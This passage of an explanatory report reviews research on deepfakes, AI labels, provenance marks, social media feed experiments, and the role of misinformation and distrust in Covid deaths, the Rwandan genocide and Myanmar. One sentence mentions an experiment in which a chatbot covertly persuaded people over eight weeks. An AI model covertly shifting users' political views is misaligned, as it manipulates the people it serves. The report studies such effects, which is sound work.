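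But the same readers then used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by about 2.5% over the next three days compared with the control group's. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the control group. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model. If AI makes every source less reliable but a good newspaper can filter out some fakes, the newspaper becomes more valuable relative to other sources, even though readers trust it slightly less.

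Trust and use can therefore move in opposite directions, so a falling trust score does not by itself show that people have stopped listening.

The result may not apply to people who have no news source they trust. About 94% of the participants already paid for the newspaper. The rise in visits came from heavy readers, and light readers didn't visit more often. Someone who thinks all newspapers lie might react to the same quiz by giving up on news. The rise in concern probably wore off, since a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern.

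Labels on AI content also seem to cause only limited doubt. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It didn't change support for the policy or make people more worried about misinformation in general.

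Readers who saw the label doubted the same words that others accepted, so some of their doubt was undeserved. That doubt may also fade as people learn about generative AI. When Wang and colleagues first explained what the technology is, the label's effect on perceived accuracy shrank by about two-thirds. About half of the people they surveyed in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

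### Caution or cynicism?

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) describes two ways a society full of fakes could go wrong. People could believe convincing fabrications, or they could stop believing anything, including true evidence. He argues that distrusting all digital evidence could be rational for each person, even though it would make it slower and more expensive for everyone to establish what happened.

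Caution differs from cynicism in that a cautious person mainly doubts the fakes. Suppose someone believes 80 out of 100 real videos and 40 out of 100 fakes. If a warning changes these numbers to 75 and 20, the person has become more cautious and is better informed overall. If it changes them to 45 and 5, the person has become more cynical, because they have stopped believing 35 real videos and are no better at telling real videos from fakes.

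People can't achieve the good outcome by looking harder. The quiz scores were close to guessing, and *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfake videos from real ones and overestimated their ability. That overconfidence may be fading. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) describes a British poll from March 2026 in which only 3% said it was very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated.

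Caution is therefore useful only if people choose their sources well, which they do to some extent. In the same poll, 88% distrusted social media platforms to provide accurate information and 8% trusted them, while government department websites were the only source that more people trusted than distrusted. People still trusted some sources, but more people distrusted than trusted each of the other institutions in the poll, including every kind that might have to confirm or correct a government warning.

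About four in five people in the poll were concerned about political misinformation. Of these, 48% (about 38% of all adults) said it had harmed their trust in political institutions, and 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had affected how likely they were to vote. These figures are much more alarming than the experimental ones, but they are weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and the questions were about misinformation in general, whether or not AI produced it.

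People in the experiments mostly responded with caution and a little undeserved doubt. None of the experiments found anything like a collapse of belief in real evidence. But they tested only one or two exposures, mostly on people in stable democracies, so they can't rule out a gradual loss of belief over many years. One expert whom Jackson and Conroy consulted feared that many people would stop trying to work out the truth if it became "too cognitively laborious".

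Waiting to verify information would be more dangerous in an emergency. Someone who can safely wait a day for a newspaper to verify a video of a bribe could die if they waited that long to find out whether an evacuation order was real.

### Proving that something is real

Because fakes are difficult to detect, many people want to mark genuine material instead. A *provenance mark* is a record attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it has been edited. A camera or publisher can sign this record with a secret digital key, so that later tampering is detectable. Full Fact wants the law to require large platforms, search engines and AI systems to label AI-generated content consistently.

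Marks on genuine videos help much more once nearly everyone uses them. Suppose there are 100 genuine videos and 100 fakes, and no fake has a valid mark. If only five of the genuine videos are marked, an unmarked video is still about as likely to be real as fake. If 95 are marked, an unmarked video is about 95% likely to be fake. This would help most viewers but hurt some witnesses, because someone who films a massacre and removes the mark to stay anonymous would look like a forger.

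Forgers can avoid the marks meant to identify AI content. Ferrara points out that people can remove or weaken watermarks, and that some AI tools never add them. Detection software isn't a reliable backup, because it makes more mistakes on compressed or re-encoded files.

Even a perfect digital signature proves only which device or publisher a file came from. A camera that signs its files would have correctly certified the 1898 footage of toy boats as an authentic, unedited recording.

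Tech Policy Press's *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* adds that a certificate is useless to people who distrust whoever issued it. If residents think the health ministry lies, its signature on a video is unlikely to change their minds.

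## Did social media polarise societies and lower trust?

Social media is the closest precedent for generative AI as a technology that changes what billions of people read. Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and similar platforms choose which posts each user sees using *feed algorithms*, a form of AI that favours posts the user is likely to click on, like or answer. People feared that these algorithms would divide societies and destroy trust long before people worried about chatbots, so researchers have had more time to study the algorithms' effects.

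Social media is only partly comparable to generative AI. A feed algorithm mostly chooses among posts that people wrote, while generative AI writes new material. Social media also lets people insult their opponents in front of an audience that may applaud, while a chatbot usually talks to one person in private. Chatbots might therefore mislead people even if social media did no harm, and they might not make people more hostile even if social media did. The evidence from social media is more useful for general questions, such as how much attitudes change when an algorithm changes what people read, and whether the change lasts.

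### Democracies and autocracies

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics. In autocracies and emerging democracies, the articles often linked digital media to people participating more in politics and consuming more information. In established democracies, they more often linked it to lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation. One possible reason is that the internet gives people in autocracies news that state media hide, which people in democracies could already get from a free press.

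Many of the articles in the review report only correlations, so Stephan Lewandowsky, one of its authors, overstates the evidence when he says in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that social media use "causes" polarisation and lower trust in mature democracies. For example, people who already distrust politicians may spend more time online looking for others who agree. The review covers articles only up to 2021, so it leaves out the largest experiments. Hendrix notes in *Cause for concern on role of digital media in decline of democracy* that far more studies come from the United States and Europe than from elsewhere, which makes the findings about autocracies less certain.

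*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) has better evidence of cause and effect. It combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with data on the spread of 3G mobile networks, which brought fast internet to phones in some regions earlier than in others. If approval of the government falls in a region when 3G arrives, but not in similar regions still waiting for it, the internet is probably the reason.

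Guriev and colleagues found that, on average, government approval fell as 3G spread. It fell only where the government didn't censor the internet, and it fell further where the government censored newspapers and television. People in regions with 3G also became more aware of real scandals, such as those in the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval.

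Much of the lost approval was therefore deserved. This supports the claim that new technology can lower trust across whole countries, but not that it does so mainly by deceiving people. It also seems to conflict with the review, since the least corrupt countries are mostly established democracies, where the review found trust falling. The two may differ because approval of the current government is not the same as trust in institutions, or because some of the review's correlations aren't causal.

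Distrust had political consequences even where governments deserved it. As mobile internet spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and, among opposition parties, only anti-establishment populists gained. Voters who correctly judge a government to be corrupt may replace it with one that is no better at handling an emergency.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of large experiments. Meta couldn't block publication, and the academics took no money from the company. But Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, notes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

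*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested the idea that people live in "echo chambers", where they hear only from their own side. The typical American Facebook user got about half of all posts from sources that shared the user's politics, and 15% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most posts had nothing to do with politics.

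They then changed the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers for three months, which cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 54% to 36%. This had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, belief in false claims and respect for election norms. The researchers could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and most estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

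In another experiment over the same three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes didn't detectably change.

For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them, chosen at random, $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. On both platforms, affective polarisation was about 0.03 standard deviations lower among the people who stayed away longer, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The two groups' views on whether the election was legitimate also barely differed.

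Leaving Facebook made people about 0.1 standard deviations worse at recognising recent news events. It may also have made them slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. If so, Facebook was spreading both real news and falsehoods to the same users.

The effect on polarisation looks less trivial compared with the national trend. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that American affective polarisation has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the estimate of 0.031 for Facebook is right, five extra weeks without it undid about a year and a half of that growth. But that is only about 3.5% of the total growth over 42 years, which is nearly 0.9 standard deviations. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterms, had a larger effect on a related measure, reducing disagreement about policy by 0.10 standard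 deviations.

### Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed Facebook's algorithm during the study. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed didn't report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the comparison group had therefore seen less misinformation than usual. From separate Facebook data, they estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period.

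Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. As a rough estimate, if the measures had removed 24% of such posts from the algorithmic feed and none from the chronological one, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). That is 22% fewer than in the chronological feed, about half the reported difference. The true correction may be smaller because the measures began almost halfway through the experiment, although a surge in election falsehoods could have hidden part of their effect.

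Meta's measures also weaken the evidence that the algorithm doesn't polarise people. If it normally polarises them by showing inflammatory posts, switching it off will have a smaller effect once Meta has already toned it down. But the people with chronological feeds saw considerably more untrustworthy content than the comparison group and their attitudes didn't measurably change, which still suggests that a few months of extra exposure has little effect on attitudes.

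### Two experiments on X

Researchers later found ways to experiment on X without the company's cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds. A large language model identified posts that combined several signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

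The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Americans completed it. Feeds stayed normal for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added about 11 a day to others'. People rated the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The margin of error on each figure was about two degrees.

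Piccardi and colleagues say these shifts equal about three years of change in American polarisation. The effect must level off or fade with longer exposure, because cooling of 2.5 degrees a week would add up to about 130 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended. They do show that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, and that AI can reduce hostility as well as spread it. The less hostile feeds had no significant effect on how much people used X.

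Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X was using in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithm beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and switching it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

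| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Overall, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not measurably move them back. All four figures in the last column are statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas a reversal would have produced falls about as large as the rises in the middle column.

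The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

This helps explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm had no effect in 2020, when its users had already spent years with it. But the people who were avoiding X's algorithm before the experiment had chosen to, and may react to it differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, but couldn't adjust for personality.

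X's algorithm moved some people to the right, but neither switch affected affective polarisation, or how much the two sides dislike each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can have lasting effects on opinion, but it provides no evidence that the Facebook studies missed a lasting effect on hostility.

The effect on opinion was also several times larger than the 0.034 standard deviations that Velez's team measured after eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot. The two studies covered different issues, but the contrast makes sense because X's algorithm chose most of what its users saw, while the chatbot added only a few sentences. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. In an emergency, this drop could matter more than the shift in opinion, because users would see fewer reports from people whose job is to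 check facts.

### Averages and the fringe

Researchers also disagree about how many people see falsehoods. In *Nature* in 2024, Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated among a fringe who look for it. In the same journal, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation does more harm than such averages show. For example, a minority who believe an election was stolen can disrupt it even if the average voter does not believe this.

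Data from 2020 give each side some support. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) covers every active adult account in the United States. A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught it posting falsehoods. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the typical Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5% (about 5.8 million of Facebook's 231 million American adults), it made up about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

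For three months, the researchers removed most of these sources' posts from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers, which cut exposure by about 70%. They found no change in polarisation, trust in the media or belief in false claims, even among the heaviest consumers, although the estimates for that group were less precise.

Rizoiu calls the study good science but warns against reading too much into it. Fact-checkers catch only some falsehoods, and the study treated any source they missed as trustworthy. The researchers also removed only about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day, at a time when Meta's emergency measures had already reduced misinformation in everyone's feed. Meta has since ended its American fact-checking programme, so exposure to misinformation may now be higher than in 2020.

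A study that didn't depend on Meta's definitions reached a similar result. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tracked the apps and websites that Americans used during the 2020 election and the Covid-19 pandemic, and repeatedly asked them to judge true and false claims circulating at the time. People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram were no worse at telling true claims from false ones. This wasn't an experiment, and time spent on a platform is a crude measure of what someone saw there, but a large and widespread effect should have been visible.

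Budak's side therefore has the stronger case about ordinary users. There is much less evidence about the fringe, and a fringe of 2.5% could matter in the quarantined city if only just enough residents were obeying the order for it to contain the epidemic. But the posts make a difference only if they sway people who would otherwise have obeyed. Heavy consumers of falsehoods may already distrust the government, and many of them would ignore the order even without seeing the posts.

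### What experiments on individuals can miss

If one resident of a smoggy city stops driving, the air they breathe doesn't noticeably improve, even if traffic causes most of the smog, because everyone else still drives. An experiment comparing the air breathed by residents who stopped driving with the air breathed by those who didn't would wrongly suggest that cars don't cause smog.

Social media could work in the same way. The 23,377 people in the like-minded experiment were about one in 10,000 of Facebook's American users, so their friends, newspapers and politicians had no reason to change their behaviour because of it. If Facebook had made all these groups more hostile over the years, participants would have met that hostility whether or not their own feeds changed, and the experiment could not have measured the effect. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies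 to the chatbot experiments. Economists call such society-wide changes *general equilibrium* effects.

The effects on other people can be large. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, a Facebook message before the 2010 US congressional elections led about 60,000 additional recipients to vote, as well as another 280,000 people through its effect on their close friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes.

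*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm than after reading posts in chronological order. Algorithms might also change what people write. If divisive posts get more attention, users learn to write more of them. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes this as a feedback loop, in which people seek status by repeating whatever the algorithm rewards. The evidence that divisive posts get more attention is mixed. In Piccardi's data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

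Slow effects are even harder to detect. If American affective polarisation grows by 0.021 standard deviations a year, it grows by about 0.005 in three months. Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect an effect only if it was at least 0.019. Even if Facebook caused all the growth and their experiment stopped it completely, the effect would have been about a quarter of that size. They would have noticed if the experiment had quickly reversed years of earlier polarisation, but not if it had only prevented new polarisation.

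None of this is evidence that social media does slow, society-wide harm. Someone could use the same reasoning to defend almost any theory after a disappointing experiment, including the theory that social media slowly makes people more tolerant. Society-wide effects can also cancel out individual ones, for example if alarm about falsehoods leads newspapers to check more of them.

To find out whether social media polarised societies and lowered trust, researchers need to compare whole communities. Guriev's team did this by studying the arrival of 3G, which affected nearly everyone in a region at once, including people's friends and local politicians. They found real effects on government approval and voting, which depended heavily on how corrupt and how censored the country was. Even this method would miss a change that affected the whole country at once. For example, if the internet made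 coverage in national newspapers angrier, readers with and without 3G would both see it.

### Does hostility weaken democracy?

Affective polarisation contributes to a catastrophe only if it changes what people do. A popular theory is that people who hate an opposing party will let their own side break the rules to keep the other party out of power, for instance by ignoring courts or rejecting an election result. If so, a divided country could lose the institutions it needs in an emergency.

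David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood tested this theory in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2023). Their experiments changed how warmly Americans felt towards the other party, but not how much they supported democratic norms. This is plausible, since someone can detest a party and still think it should take office when it wins.

The Facebook experiments add little evidence about the effects of polarisation. Nyhan's team found no effect on respect for election norms, but their experiment hadn't changed affective polarisation either, so it couldn't test whether polarisation weakens that respect.

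Broockman's result is a serious problem for the theory, but the experiments changed people's feelings only briefly, which may not have the same effects as decades of dislike. They also measured the views of ordinary citizens, whereas politicians and officials usually decide whether to obey a court or accept an election defeat. Hostile voters might support democratic norms in a survey and still re-elect a leader who breaks them. Even if the norms survive, polarisation could do harm by stopping parties from agreeing on a response to a pandemic or by making people reject advice because it comes from the other side.

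International comparisons make it harder to blame the internet for polarisation in general. In *Cross-country trends in affective polarization* (2024), Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured affective polarisation in 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. Polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six, although internet use grew enormously in all 12. The internet may still have made polarisation worse in countries where something else, such as the party system or partisan television, was already driving people apart.

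If generative AI follows the same pattern, its effects will differ greatly between countries that use the same products, and those countries are unlikely to all become ungovernable at once. But the 12 countries in the comparison have relatively strong institutions, so they are a poor guide to places such as Myanmar, where hate speech spread on Facebook before soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority.

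## Have false information and distrust caused mass deaths or wars?

False information has killed people. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* mentions hundreds of Iranians who died in March 2020 after drinking alcohol, when rumours presented it as protection against Covid-19. The cause of those deaths is clear because the supposed remedy was poisonous. In larger disasters, viruses, armies and governments also contribute to the deaths, so researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without the lies and distrust.

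### Trust and Covid-19 infections

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infections in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They first adjusted for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as altitude, population density and the seasons. Then they tested whether 28 other measures predicted the remaining differences. Official scores for pandemic preparedness and measures of health-care capacity did not predict them.

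The model suggests that the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and 40.3% fewer if people everywhere had trusted each other as much as Danes do. Denmark is at about the 75th percentile for trust in government.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of avoidable deaths. Bollyky and colleagues estimated 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide and 3.4 deaths per 1,000 infections. With a world population of 7.7 billion, that is about 3.3 billion infections and 11 million deaths. If the avoidable infections were as deadly as the rest, Danish levels of trust in government would have saved about 1.5 million lives, and Danish levels of trust in other people about 4.6 million.

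The estimate for trust in government is very uncertain. The reduction in infections could be from 5.7% to 17.8%, and the fatality rate from 2.4 to 4.8 per 1,000. Using the lowest value of each gives about 0.5 million deaths, and the highest gives 2.9 million. The true figure could be zero, because all these calculations assume that low trust caused the extra infections. Bollyky and colleagues say that their study wasn't designed to establish causes.

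Other explanations are possible. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more corruption and inequality, either of which could itself help a virus spread. Some of the trust surveys date from after the pandemic began, so people may have trusted their government because it was handling the virus well. The researchers also tested trust in other people and trust in government separately, so the two effects overlap and we can't add them together.

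Trust in science had no significant association with infections. This counts against the view that false claims about medicine are the main danger, though the result may just reflect a crude survey question. It is also unclear how trust reduced infections. More trusting countries vaccinated more people, but they already had fewer infections before vaccines were available.

Flawed data could bias the comparison in either direction. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with more trust in health workers had more complete Covid-19 data. If distrustful countries missed more of their infections, the real gap between them and trusting countries would be larger than it looks. But Bollyky and colleagues used models to correct for missing infections, and errors in those models could have exaggerated the gap.

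Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found fewer deaths where people trusted each other more. This makes it more likely that trust really does reduce deaths, but neither study estimates how much of the distrust came from false information. Distrust can also have other causes, such as officials taking bribes.

### Deaths among Republicans and Democrats

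In the United States, attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines differed greatly between Republicans and Democrats. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched the deaths of 538,159 people in Ohio and Florida to 2017 voting records. They used deaths before the pandemic to predict how many people in each group would normally have died, and counted any deaths above that number as excess.

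Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates before all adults could get a COVID-19 vaccine. From April to December 2021, when all adults could get one, deaths were 25.8% above normal among Republicans and 18.1% above normal among Democrats. The gap was still 7.7 percentage points after adjusting for age and state. If half of the expected deaths were among Republicans, the gap amounts to about 3,500 additional deaths in the study's data.

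The timing suggests that vaccine refusal caused the gap, which was largest in counties with low vaccination rates. But Wallace and colleagues didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated. Republicans may also have differed from Democrats in their health, income or insurance, and the Delta variant could have made those differences matter more in 2021. The gap appeared mainly in Ohio, with little difference in Florida, so it may not hold for the whole country.

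*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found a partisan gap earlier, between October 2020 and February 2021, when few people had been vaccinated. Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning counties. The two results may be compatible, because Wallace and colleagues compared people in the same state, who mostly lived under the same rules. Their comparison would have missed deaths that loose rules caused among voters of both parties.

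Neither study measured the effect of false information. A Republican could have refused a vaccine because they believed a conspiracy theory, followed a politician's advice, disliked being told what to do or thought the risk was low.

### Misleading stories about vaccines

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tried to isolate the effect of information. They showed survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured how each one changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and AI to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of the American vaccine rollout, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

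The stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most harm per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. In total, unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged stories did. The most viewed was a Chicago Tribune report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The doctor did die, but the headline encouraged readers to blame the vaccine before anyone knew the cause.

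MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) says that without these vaccine-sceptical stories, as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated. This is a rough estimate. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the average fall in vaccination intentions as 2.3 percentage points, or about 5.3 million of Facebook's 231 million adult users in America. The 3 million figure therefore implies that a little over half of the people whose intentions changed acted on that change.

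To convert this into deaths, we need to know how much higher the death rate was among unvaccinated people. *Communication of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media by Physicians in the US* gives death rates of 271 per 100,000 unvaccinated people and 82 per 100,000 vaccinated people, a difference of 189. *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023) suggests a larger difference. It estimates that vaccination could have prevented 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated adults between May 2021 and September 2022. If about 50 million adults were unvaccinated on average over that period, that is 464 preventable deaths per 100,000.

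| Case | People who missed a vaccine | Extra deaths per 100,000 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sceptical stories, lower death rate | 3 million | 189 | 5,700 |
| All sceptical stories, higher death rate | 3 million | 464 | 14,000 |
| Most people later change their minds | 0.5 million | 189 | 900 |
| Flagged falsehoods only, lower death rate | 65,000 | 189 | 120 |
| Flagged falsehoods only, higher death rate | 65,000 | 464 | 300 |

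Even the highest estimate is about 6% of the deaths that Jia and colleagues attribute to people not being vaccinated. The estimates could change considerably depending on the age of the people the stories deterred from vaccination, since about 59% of those preventable deaths were among people aged 65 or over. If the stories mostly deterred people in their twenties, far fewer people would have died than estimated.

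The estimates could also be too low. They cover three months of links on one platform, and leave out television, conversations, and Facebook posts and videos that didn't link to a popular story. They also exclude anyone who caught the virus from a person who had refused a vaccine. But participants in the experiments stated their intentions soon after reading a headline, and effects like this often fade, which would make the estimates too high.

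The most influential story in this study was a true report from an established newspaper, which suggests that detecting fakes would not solve the problem. AI may have done little harm here by inventing stories, but it could do more by selecting or summarising real ones misleadingly.

A similar but smaller crisis in Samoa also began with real deaths. In July 2018, two children died because nurses had mistakenly mixed a measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant. Campaigners on Facebook used the deaths to discourage vaccination, and *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* reports that coverage fell to 31%. An outbreak in 2019 killed 83 people in a population of about 200,000. We can't blame the campaigners for all of these deaths, because the government had also suspended the vaccine for months. The authorities ended the outbreak by vaccinating 95% of eligible people.

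### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between 500,000 and one million people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged the Hutu majority to kill them. An international court later convicted the station's founders of inciting genocide.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much violence the radio station RTLM caused in Rwanda. Hills block radio signals, so one village could receive RTLM while a similar village nearby could not. If more people joined the killing in villages with better reception, the broadcasts probably caused the difference. The study measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in each village, a total of about 509,000 across the country.

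He attributed about 51,000 of these perpetrators, or 10%, to the station. The share was much larger among organised militias (about 22,000 of 77,000) than among other civilians (about 29,000 of 432,000). Most of the effect on militias came from villages whose neighbours had good reception, which suggests that listeners went to nearby villages and recruited people there. Reception of another station, which didn't call for genocide, had no such effect.

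If the 10% of perpetrators attributed to the station caused 10% of the deaths, the station caused between 50,000 and 100,000 deaths. The number would be higher if the militias did most of the killing, as researchers believe, and lower if the extra perpetrators mostly joined groups that would have killed the same victims without them.

The political scientist Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, doubts that radio was a main cause of the Rwandan genocide. The genocide happened all over the country, but the radio station RTLM probably didn't reach all of it. The killing also didn't start earliest in the areas most likely to receive the station. Most of the killing was over by mid-May, before many of the most extreme broadcasts on record.

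Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, and about 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part. None named radio as their main reason. Most said that local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. Perpetrators may lie, but they had little reason to deny the radio's influence, because blaming it would have made them look less guilty.

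The two researchers disagree less than it seems. The other 15% said radio did lead them to take part, which is close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%. They were also more likely to have led attacks or committed more violence, which fits his finding that the station mainly mobilised militias. Straus cautions that the most violent men may simply have been keener listeners.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. The typical village had a signal in only a tenth of its area, but people often gathered around a radio wherever one worked. He also found that knowing a village's reception didn't improve predictions of how many people there took part in the genocide. Danning summarised the work in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, the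 free-speech organisation that employed him.

His criticism lowers confidence in the 10% figure but doesn't show that the true figure is smaller. If reception is a poor measure of listening and the errors are random, the study would tend to underestimate the station's effect. The prediction test is also weak evidence, because a factor that caused 10% of the violence could be hard to detect among larger causes and ordinary variation between villages.

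In Rwanda, many listeners found the radio station RTLM credible and were suspicious of the government's official station. RTLM also correctly told them that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsis. Distrust was therefore not the main problem, and more distrust of RTLM would probably have saved lives.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya in 2017, after soldiers, politicians and activists had spent years spreading hatred of them. Most internet users in the country went online through Facebook. Marzuki Darusman, who led a United Nations inquiry, said that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018).

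The inquiry's written report was more cautious. It described decades of discrimination and called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate (Opinio Juris, *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'*, 2018). It also called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to violence (quoted in Silicon Republic). There is no estimate for Myanmar comparable to Yanagizawa-Drott's for Rwanda, so we don't know what share of the deaths, if any, Facebook was responsible for.

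The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analysed 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that investigators found Myanmar's army had secretly created a network of pages that could reach millions of people, and used it in a "systematic and coordinated" way to spread fear of the Rohingya.

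This is strong evidence that the army thought propaganda was useful, but weaker evidence that the killings depended on it. Soldiers carried out the attacks under their generals' command, so the generals didn't need to persuade the public to take part. The posts may instead have helped recruit local accomplices or made other citizens less willing to object.

### Who started the violence?

Governments or armies led the mass killings in both Myanmar and Rwanda. The United Nations inquiry named Myanmar's commander-in-chief and five generals as the main suspects. Euronews (2018) reports that the inquiry also accused the civilian government of destroying documents and letting hate speech thrive. In Rwanda, extremists controlled the army, the militias and the radio station RTLM by the time most of the killing began.

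Leaders also influenced how people behaved in the pandemic. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, repeatedly dismissed the danger of Covid-19. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities where more people had voted for him. His voters may have differed in other ways that affected their risk, but the pattern is consistent with people following a leader they trusted.

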